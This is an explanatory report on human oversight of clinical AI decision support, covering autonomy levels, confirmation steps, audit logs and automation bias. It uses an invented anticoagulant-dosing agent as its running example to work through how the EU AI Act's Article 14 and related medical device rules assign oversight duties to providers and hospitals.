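# Human oversight of AI clinical decision support: confirmation steps, audit of automated actions, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

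## Clinical AI that advises, prepares and acts, and the people who oversee it

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians patient-specific information, advice or prepared actions. Common examples include warnings that two drugs interact, reminders that a blood test is overdue, and order sets, which are ready-made lists of tests and treatments for a common condition. Human oversight means that people check the software's output, correct it, and stop the software when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes part of this oversight a legal duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

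Most decision support runs inside the electronic health record, the digital file that holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, medication list and notes. Doctors also use the record to enter orders that the pharmacy, the laboratory or the ward nurse then carries out, so software with permission to write to the record is close to treating the patient. A few companies supply these record systems, and a feature one of them adds can reach a large share of a country's hospitals. Epic, the largest vendor in the United States, held more than 42% of the country's acute care hospital market and nearly 55% of the beds in 2024, according to market research that Healthcare Dive cites.

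### From showing advice to preparing the order

Older decision support mostly showed an alert and left the doctor to write the order if they agreed. Newer tools also write the order. Southwick reported in *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback* (2026) that Epic released an AI charting tool for doctors in February 2026 and for nurses in March. The tool records the conversation during a visit and uses it to draft the clinician's note and, according to Epic, queue orders. Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review the drafts and suggested orders before placing the orders.

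On 3 August 2026, four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using a redesigned office visit built around the same assistant. One of them, a physician assistant, spent the first fifteen minutes of an appointment inspecting the incisions of a patient recovering from open-heart surgery and talking with the patient about diet. Meanwhile, the software drafted orders for the ointments and medications they discussed. This account comes from Epic itself, which does not report how many drafted orders were wrong.

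Doctors from WashU, the university in St. Louis, work with the BJC health system, whose clinicians receive more than five million patient messages a year. An Epic tool reads each incoming message and the relevant parts of the record, then drafts a reply. A member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft, and the software never sends anything to a patient directly.

An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a sequence of steps, such as reading a chart and preparing an order. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes, stops or hands the task to a person. In its example of a colonoscopy referral, a drafting tool would write the scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, verify the required information,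 contact the patient, offer slots, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flagged a problem. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect agents to be most valuable at first for paperwork like this, where many steps are reversible, and much less valuable for autonomous diagnosis.

Ardic (2026) reviewed the field in *Clinical AI agents* and found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

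### A running example: the anticoagulant agent

In one invented case, a 78-year-old woman takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, because she has an irregular heartbeat. Her kidneys clear part of the drug. She comes into hospital with pneumonia, and on the third morning a blood test shows that her kidney function has fallen. Keeping the same dose may let the drug build up and cause a bleed, but lowering it without good reason would leave her with less protection against a stroke.

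The hospital runs an agent for this situation. It reads the new laboratory result, takes her age and weight from the record, estimates her kidney function and checks the estimate against the drug's dosing rules. It then prepares an order for a lower dose and a short explanation. The order waits at a confirmation gate, a step that holds a proposed action until a clinician approves, changes or rejects it.

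The software company that developed the agent and sells it under its own name is the *provider* under the AI Act. The hospital is the *deployer* because it uses the agent under its own authority. The reviewing clinician is the ward doctor responsible for the patient that day. When she approves the order, she gives case-specific approval, meaning that she authorises one action for one patient before it takes effect.

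The agent can be wrong in ordinary ways. The weight in the record may date from an admission two years ago. The blood sample may have come from the patient in the next bed. Or the estimate may be right but the reduction still a bad idea, because the patient is dehydrated and her kidneys will recover by evening. The doctor can check some of this in a minute, but some of it requires going to the bedside.

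### Five levels and two boundaries

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels, A0 to A4, to distinguish between systems that could nearly all be described as "AI with a human in charge". The scale classifies a task and an action together, in the workflow where a hospital uses them, so a single product can sit at several levels at once. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the individual case. The description of a system also includes how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the action reaches and how freely the system can adapt its own scope.

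A0 is informational support, such as Epic's chart summaries, which condense a long record before a visit. Epic says clinicians use the feature more than 16 million times a month.

A1, advisory decision support, adds a recommendation or a warning, typically something like a sepsis alert. Even systems that only advise can fail badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

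At A2, human-confirmed execution, the software prepares an action that the health record system carries out once a clinician confirms it. Examples are the orders that Epic's charting tool queues, the draft replies at WashU, and the anticoagulant agent in its ordinary form.

A3 is bounded delegated action, in which the system may act within set limits without case-specific approval. In a Utah pilot run by the company Doctronic, for example, a chatbot renews prescriptions without a doctor, and the state's medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026).

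A4, adaptive autonomous management, has no such clear example in use. The nearest candidate is a programme of ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, which has chosen teams to try to build an agent for people with heart failure. The agent is meant to support patients between visits, provide certain care autonomously and call in the clinical team when needed. The four-year programme has a budget of $62.7 million, and the developers must submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, within 24 months of their contracts. Even this agent may not qualify as A4. One of the teams, Updoc, plans to use clinician-written rules to check every proposed action against approved protocols before execution, and a system constrained that tightly looks more like A3.

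The anticoagulant agent could work at any of the five levels, with much the same calculation underneath.

| Level | What the software does when kidney function falls | Who authorises the new dose |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the kidney results as a trend beside the current dose | The doctor, who works out the dose and writes the order |
| A1, advisory decision support | Displays advice to lower the dose | The doctor, who writes the order |
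| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order and holds it at the confirmation gate | The doctor, for this patient, before the order takes effect |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Lowers the dose itself, within limits | The hospital, in advance, for every patient inside the limits |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages the drug over weeks, changing doses and test dates as results arrive | The hospital, in advance, for a whole course of treatment |

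Liu and Liu focus mainly on two points on this scale. One is the boundary between A1 and A2, which they call the action-enablement boundary, where the software first prepares something executable. The calculation may be identical on both sides, but the doctor's work changes. At A1 she has to build the order herself, and she may notice that the weight is absurd while choosing the drug and typing the dose. At A2 the order already exists and one click releases it. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a doctor who clicks without looking meets only part of the requirement.

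The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the system acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. People decide in advance, for a class of patients, which drugs the system can adjust, by how much, and which patients to exclude. The system then lowers the 78-year-old woman's dose without a doctor first reviewing her case and agreeing to the change.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Utah draft law of 24 November 2026 that draws the same line. The draft separates assistive systems, which take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, from two classes that act without such review beforehand. (A "provider" in Utah's sense is a health professional, not the AI Act's software company.) Under the draft, review is not meaningful if it covers only a sample of the outputs,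 happens after the output has reached the patient, or lets the action go ahead unless the clinician stops it. Nor is it meaningful if the clinician is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output properly. If the anticoagulant order took effect after thirty minutes of silence from the doctor, Utah would treat it as an action without review. Liu and Liu's definition suggests the same, since silence is not explicit authorisation. A system with a confirmation gate could therefore stop qualifying as A2 if the hospital staffed the gate badly.

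Other fields have similar scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and marks Level 3 as the point where advisory support becomes delegated execution. These levels describe who authorises what, but they are easily misread as a measure of danger. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, treats informing, recommending and executing as overlapping modes. It denies that they form a universal scale of autonomy or risk, because the consequences depend on the task, the setting and how easily someone can reverse the action. That seems right, since a sepsis alert at A1 that fails to fire for a dying patient does more harm than an agent at A3 that books the wrong appointment.

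Some systems are also hard to place on the scale. Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of software that screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The software places no order, but no specialist reviews the individual case, so it could belong at A1 or A3, depending on whether releasing a result counts as an action. Liu and Liu themselves ask for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way. They also present greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain right for a given task.

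### Before, during and afterwards

People can oversee an action before it takes effect, while the system is operating, or afterwards. A diagram by AMIA, the American professional association for medical informatics, uses three common labels. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews the output before any action. With a "human on the loop", the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With a "human out of the loop", the AI decides and acts without human review. The diagram has no separate label for review afterwards, which a hospital can add to any of the three.

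Requiring a doctor to confirm an action beforehand is the only form of oversight that can keep a wrong dose from reaching the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore places human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, rather than relying on a nominal review at the end. Each confirmation takes a clinician's attention. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes allocating that attention by risk, with explicit thresholds for what runs automatically, what needs confirmation and what the agent must escalate. Monitoring laboratory values and spotting missing tests fall in the automatic category. Changing an anticoagulant dose is hard to put there because a mistake can cause a bleed or a stroke.

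Oversight during operation means someone can watch the system work and interrupt it. Suppose the laboratory changes the units for a kidney test, and the agent starts to propose dose reductions for half the ward. A pharmacist who sees the proposals pile up can suspend the agent before the evening drug round. But Roberts and Kowalczyk point out that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so in practice people supervise it through the record of those steps. ARPA-H is funding a team at Stanford University to build a second AI system that monitors the heart-failure agents continuously and detects unsafe recommendations in real time. This system would help with speed, but a person would still have to respond to its alarms.

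Oversight after the fact relies on the audit log, an automatic record of what a system and its users did, and when. Reviewing the log comes too late for a patient who has already bled, but it can uncover patterns that no single case reveals. Clinicians saw the sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time and, as Sánchez observes, could not judge its performance across a population. Similarly, the ward doctor who approves four dose reductions a week cannot know that the agent reduces doses too often in underweight patients, but someone who reads six months of logged proposals might notice it.

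### Automation bias

Human oversight depends on the overseer noticing errors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, makes this less likely. Aviation researchers described it first, and later studies documented it in clinical decision support.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a ward doctor approves the lower dose an AI agent proposed, although the chart in front of her shows yesterday's weight, which would have changed the calculation. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a patient's kidney function falls, but the agent fails to detect the result because it arrived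 under an unfamiliar code, and the doctor, who is used to the agent flagging such results, leaves the dose unchanged. Experiments with clinicians have produced both kinds of error.

Omission is the harder of the two to design oversight for, because a confirmation step cannot catch an order the agent never proposed. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a novice nurse who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything".

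The same essay contrasts her with an experienced nurse who has alert fatigue and, after dozens of false sepsis alarms, dismisses each new one by reflex. Because reviewers can accept too much or reject too much, a fair test of oversight needs two measures. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewing clinician corrects or rejects. The wrongful-change rate is the share of its correct outputs that the clinician rejects or makes worse. A doctor who refused every dose reduction would have a perfect catch rate but would leave some patients on a dangerous dose.

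Hospitals rarely get either number from everyday use, since nobody marks the outputs as right or wrong in advance. They can, however, count edits. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic and its customers monitor how many changes clinicians make to AI drafts, as one guard against errors. If that number falls over a year, the drafts may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped reading them closely. To tell which, a hospital would need some drafts it already knew were wrong.

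## Which clinical systems the EU AI Act's oversight rules cover, and from when

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, so a hospital has to classify a tool before it can tell whether the oversight rules apply. As of December 2026, the article is not yet binding, but it will apply to some triage and eligibility systems from 2 December 2027 and to most diagnostic and treatment software from 2 August 2028. Before then, a separate reform of the medical device rules may again change how the Act applies to devices.

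The Act covers software only if it is an AI system, meaning roughly that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the full definition and this year's changes. A fixed table that triggers an alert whenever a doctor prescribes two listed drugs together probably doesn't meet the definition. The anticoagulant agent does, because even if its dosing formula is fixed, it has to infer from a messy chart which patient needs a new order. The Act also applies to an American vendor if a hospital in the EU uses the system's output.

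### Medical devices that need a notified body

Most clinical AI becomes high-risk through Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. First, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. These laws include the EU regulations on medical devices (MDR) and in vitro diagnostics (IVDR). Second, the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on the market. For medical devices, a notified body does this assessment. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate to check devices and their manufacturers.

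The MDR sorts devices into risk classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but the higher classes need a notified body. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

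Rule 11 leaves little diagnostic or treatment software in class I. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk, except for a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves. The anticoagulant agent would be in class IIb or III, since a wrong dose can cause a serious bleed. This holds whether it only advises the doctor, prepares an order for her or changes the dose itself, because Rule 11 concerns what people use the information for. A doctor's confirmation does not exempt the software from the rule.

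In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, and the AI Act's advisory board jointly published guidance on how the Act and the medical device rules fit together. MDCG 2025-6 explains that the device class determines whether the AI is high-risk under the Act, and that a high-risk label does not raise the device class. The guidance is not binding, and it predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act.

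The Omnibus narrowed the device route slightly. AI that serves only user assistance, efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a scanner's AI feature that arranges images in the order a radiologist prefers may seem to be only a convenience, but it could still count as a safety component if a fault might hide an image. The exception for dangerous failures may therefore greatly reduce the exemption's effect in hospitals. The exemption also applies only to components, not to software that is itself the medical device.

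### Triage and access to public services

Annex III lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. Two of them matter most to health services. The first is use by or for a public authority to decide whether someone is eligible for essential public services, including health care. The second is use in emergencies to classify calls, set priorities for sending ambulances, and triage patients. Software that scores applicants for publicly funded home care would come under the first, and software that ranks the people in an emergency department's waiting room under the second.

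Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The device route has no such exemption. The provider must document this judgement before marketing the system, and must register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. A tool that gives each arriving patient an urgency score almost certainly does this, so it would remain high-risk even if a nurse had the final say over the queue.

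Emergency triage software that is also a medical device meets both tests. Article 113, which sets the application dates, has no separate date for systems that meet both. A careful provider would plan for the earlier of the two tests' dates, which is in December 2027.

### Four borderline cases

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed that date and has since issued draft guidelines. Because these are not final, the cases below rest mainly on the wording of the AI Act and the MDR.

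Whether the oversight rules cover a clinical system depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. Under the Act, evidence of that purpose includes the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's advertising and sales statements. A company therefore can't rely on a manual that calls its product an administrative aid if its brochure promises that the product catches missed diagnoses.

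A note-taking tool that turns a conversation into a clinic note has no medical purpose of its own, so it is probably not a device and not high-risk. This is true even though a note that omits an allergy can hurt someone, because the rule about dangerous failures helps decide what counts as a safety component, but the component must still belong to a product that needs outside assessment. A tool that also queues an order the doctor has just spoken aloud is still close to dictation, but if it proposes a drug that nobody in the room mentioned, it supplies information for a treatment decision and Rule 11 becomes relevant. Epic's charting tool could fit either description, depending on how it arrives at the orders it queues.

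Software that drafts messages to patients divides in a similar way. A draft that offers three appointment times is clerical, but one that tells a patient with heart failure to take an extra water tablet tonight contains treatment advice for an individual patient, even if a nurse reads it before sending. If the same software also sorts the inbox by urgency, that may count as emergency triage under Annex III. It probably doesn't for a routine clinic inbox, but the answer is less clear for an out-of-hours service.

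A hospital that develops a sepsis model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, because the Act counts supply for one's own use as putting a system into service. But Article 5(5) of the MDR lets health institutions make and use their own devices without a notified body if they meet certain conditions, including showing that no equivalent device on the market meets their patients' needs and not transferring the device to another legal entity. Without a notified body, the model does not meet one of the two conditions for high-risk status in Article 6(1). On a literal reading, the model would therefore be high-risk if a company sold it to the hospital but not if the hospital's own data team built it, even though the patients and the possible errors are the same.

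In the last example, a doctor asks a general chatbot about an anticoagulant dose. The chatbot does not become a medical device, because the company did not intend it for treatment decisions and one doctor's question does not change that purpose. The company can change the purpose by marketing a version to clinicians as a dosing aid, and a hospital can change it by connecting the chatbot to patient records and instructing it to recommend doses. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who repurposes a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Whether the hospital's version is high-risk again depends on the in-house exemption.

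The doctor using the general chatbot may have less protection against a wrong dose than a colleague using a certified product, but Article 14 does not cover the chatbot.

### The test in US law

In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check the reasoning behind its recommendations. A 2016 statute excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

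The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The agency expects the software to give the clinician the relevant inputs and a plain account of the method behind the recommendation. It also considers time pressure, since a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review this information. The revision relaxed the policy on software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

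An advisory version of the anticoagulant software that shows the weight, the kidney result and the dosing rule might therefore fall outside device regulation in the United States, while in the EU the same software would need assessment by a notified body. A version that changes the dose itself would not fit the American exclusion, because it does more than recommend. The American test is weak against automation bias because it concerns what the doctor *can* review, and automation bias affects doctors who could have checked but didn't.

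### The dates, and what already applies

The Omnibus moved the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had first proposed making the start date depend on supporting measures such as technical standards. Taylor Wessing reports that the legislators chose fixed dates instead and accepted that the standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready.

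| Date | What starts to apply | Clinical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions and the AI literacy duty, which the Omnibus has since amended | Hospitals must support staff in understanding the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Covers the developers of models underneath many chatbots and drafting tools |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties | Patients must generally learn that they are dealing with an AI system |
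| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems | Emergency triage and eligibility for public health services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products | AI medical devices that need a notified body |

Medical devices are still regulated during the delay. The MDR has applied since May 2021 and the IVDR since May 2022, so a company already needs a notified body's certificate to sell the anticoagulant agent in the EU.

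Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company sells its agent in June 2028 and doesn't change the design significantly, Article 14 does not apply to it that August. A major redesign in 2029 would make Article 14 apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. That deadline could matter for many public hospitals, though whether a particular hospital is a public authority may be disputed.

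### The dispute over double regulation

Manufacturers of AI devices object that they will have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same product. Two Commission proposals from late 2025 addressed this problem. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 19 November, proposed to delay the high-risk duties. A proposal of 16 December to revise the MDR and IVDR would go further by moving both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

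The move to Section B would remove most of the AI Act's direct effect on medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in that section, and Article 14 is not one of them. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the Commission would instead have to write requirements for high-risk AI into the device rules through further legal acts, taking the relevant chapter of the AI Act into account. Devices would then go through only the MDR or IVDR assessment.

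MedTech Europe, an industry trade association, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the device regulations already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a further layer adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without making devices safer. It wants the AI requirements to apply to manufacturers only through the device rules. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it adds that patients need assurance that clinical AI meets robust requirements throughout its life, and argues that Parliament's position would provide that assurance.

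This complaint has some merit, particularly while the standards are missing. But "double" overstates the burden, because Article 8 of the AI Act already lets manufacturers include their AI testing and documentation in the files they keep under the MDR. The claim that the device rules already cover the same requirements is also weaker for human oversight than for areas such as risk management. The MDR deals with usability and errors in use, but it has no separate article on human oversight and places few duties on the hospitals that use devices.

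Hospitals could see the greatest loss of clear duties from a move to Section B. The AI Act places duties directly on deployers, including hospitals. The other Section B laws generally require the Commission to take account of the Act's technical requirements for systems, which include Article 14 but not the separate article on deployers. If the device revision followed that pattern, manufacturers would probably still have to build in some means of oversight, but the hospital's duty to staff it could disappear unless legislators put that duty elsewhere.

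TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in September against using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members sell independent testing, so they have a commercial interest in keeping more of it, just as MedTech Europe's members have an interest in paying for less. Its concern about patient safety still deserves an answer, because under Section B the protection would depend on acts the Commission has yet to write.

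Parliament sided with the industry in the Omnibus negotiations, while the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules. After a failed round on 28 April 2026, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that followed the Council's position. MedTech Europe notes with some bitterness that industrial AI, after pressure from Germany, won an exemption that medical devices did not get.

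As a concession, the deal added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a law such as the MDR already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so in principle the Commission could limit Article 14 for some devices. It does not cover Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers have to plan for both regimes in full.

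### Where the device revision stands

The debate is now about the MDR and IVDR revision, whose aims go well beyond AI. In *Medical devices*, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) describes an evaluation that found the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The revision would also change how the MDR classifies software, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*.

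That change could matter as much as the move to Section B. Under the current AI Act, a device is high-risk only if it needs a notified body. If new classification rules let manufacturers certify more software themselves, that software would no longer be high-risk under the device route, even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee voted on its position. It largely kept the Commission's proposal and added some changes, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband criticised exemptions from the AI Act and a reduction in independent assessments, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the plan to exempt devices.

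The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued that day, TÜV-Verband welcomes some progress but objects to fewer independent assessments and weaker safety requirements for AI. If its reading of the Council's position is right, the member states have softened the position they defended in May.

Neither vote changes the law. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU, and the two institutions must then agree on a final text. The company behind the anticoagulant agent still has to prepare for Article 14 by 2 August 2028, but it may not know until well into 2027 or later whether the duty will apply to it under the AI Act or the MDR.

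## What Article 14 requires of providers and of hospitals

Article 14 mainly obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 obliges the hospital to supply those people. Neither article requires a doctor to approve every action the system takes or sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties but did not change the wording of either article.

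### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design high-risk systems that "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Natural persons are human beings, so a second AI system that monitors the first, like the one a Stanford team is building for heart-failure agents, could help an overseer but couldn't be the overseer. The paragraph also mentions interface tools. For the anticoagulant agent, the most important of these is the screen where the doctor approves the dose. If the agent used a two-year-old weight and the screen shows that weight without its date, the doctor has no practical way to spot the mistake.

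Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A tired doctor who approves eight waiting orders without opening them is arguably misusing the agent, but the provider could easily have predicted it.

The same paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. A company therefore can't sell an agent that regularly miscalculates kidney function and count on ward doctors to correct the errors. The German engineering association VDE similarly treats oversight as one of several risk controls in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). It says the provider must verify oversight within its risk management and assess it in the technical documentation.

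Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that changes doses itself needs stronger measures than one that waits for confirmation, perhaps a hard limit on the size of each change and an alert to the pharmacist. The same agent may also need more safeguards on a night ward where one doctor covers sixty patients than in a clinic where a pharmacist already reviews every anticoagulant order.

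The provider can build these measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The confirmation gate and the dose limit are built in, while a rule that nurses weigh every patient on admission is for the hospital to carry out. Because the paragraph doesn't expressly rank the two types, a provider might be tempted to replace an expensive design feature with an instruction in the manual.

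Recital 73 of the Act, under which systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits they can't override and respond to the human operator, counts against this. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create duties of their own, so VDE goes further than the text when it tells providers they must build in such limits.

Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

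- (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. The doctor should know, for example, that the company never tested the agent on patients who weigh less than 45 kg. Someone in the hospital should also be able to see that proposed dose reductions have tripled since Monday.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The Act emphasises this for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the agent does when it advises on a dose.
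- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the agent displays "92% confidence", the doctor needs to know whether the number refers to the kidney estimate or to the judgement that a lower dose is better for this patient.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The doctor could work out the dose herself from the start, ignore the proposal, enter a different dose, or restore the old order an hour after approving the new one.
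- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. If the agent stopped after cancelling the old order and before entering the new one, the patient would have no anticoagulant order at all, which is not a safe state.

One person probably doesn't need all five abilities, since Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural. A hospital could let any ward doctor override a dose but allow only the duty pharmacist and the IT team to stop the agent hospital-wide.

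Paragraph 5 requires two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. A hospital that wants two people to check a high-risk dose must therefore base that requirement on its own policy or on other law.

### The provider's instructions

Hospitals get much of the information they need from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must include at least the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, the provider must also give the system's performance for particular groups of patients and the specifications for the input data.

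The manual for the anticoagulant agent should therefore warn that an old weight or sudden dehydration can make the kidney estimate unreliable. It should also explain which oversight tasks the company expects the hospital to do, such as a weekly pharmacist review.

However, the accuracy figure covers only the software, and Article 13 does not expressly require the company to report how well doctors perform when they use the agent. The company could state in its manual that 96% of the proposed doses were correct in testing without mentioning whether doctors caught any of the other 4%. To decide how many doctors it needs and how long each review should take, a hospital would want to know how often doctors catch these errors.

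### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, the deployer, normally the hospital rather than the ward doctor, must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The ward doctor's personal duties come mostly from professional and liability law.

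Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support. For the doctor overseeing the agent, competence would mean understanding anticoagulants and kidney function, and training would mean knowing how this particular agent fails. Authority would mean being able to refuse a dose without first persuading a senior colleague. Support could include enough time to open the chart and a pharmacist to call when the case is unclear.

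In *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, the law firm Hogan Lovells tells hospitals to ensure competence, training and authority. VDE lists the same three conditions. Both leave out support, which may be the most important condition on a busy ward, because even a competent, trained and authorised doctor will miss things with forty orders to review in ten minutes.

The hospital is free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. It can decide which pharmacist does the weekly review and on which day, but it can't skip the review if the instructions require it.

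Where the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This makes the hospital responsible for the patient weight recorded two years earlier. The company may have designed a good dosing agent and warned about old weights, but only ward staff can weigh the patient again.

The hospital must monitor the system according to the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for such a product, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale). Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.

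If a change of laboratory units caused the agent to propose a series of wrong doses, doctors could protect their patients for now by rejecting each one. But the hospital must stop using the agent once it suspects the agent has become unsafe, even if doctors have caught every wrong dose.

| Task | The provider | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Make oversight possible | Designs the system and its interface so that people can oversee it in use | Uses the system according to the instructions |
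| Choose the measures | Builds measures in where feasible, specifies measures for the deployer, or both | Carries out the specified measures with its own staff and resources |
| Prepare the overseers | Explains the system's limits, its outputs and the oversight measures | Assigns competent, trained and authorised people and supports them |
| Address automation bias | Enables overseers to remain aware of it | Has no express duty, though its duties on training and support may imply one |
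| Keep the input data sound | Specifies the data the system needs, where appropriate | Ensures that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Watch for faults | Enables overseers to detect anomalies | Monitors use on the basis of the instructions |
| Stop the system | Provides a means of halting it in a safe state | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authority when a risk appears |

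### When a fundamental rights impact assessment applies

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies only to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III. The anticoagulant agent is high-risk as a medical device, so the hospital doesn't need this assessment.

A public hospital needs a fundamental rights impact assessment for software that ranks emergency patients or helps decide who is eligible for publicly funded care. So does a private body that provides public services, and Recital 96 mentions health care as one such service. A private hospital that treats publicly insured patients would probably need one too, but a clinic that treats only self-paying patients is harder to classify. Companies that use AI to assess risks or set prices for individual health insurance need an assessment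 even if they provide no public service.

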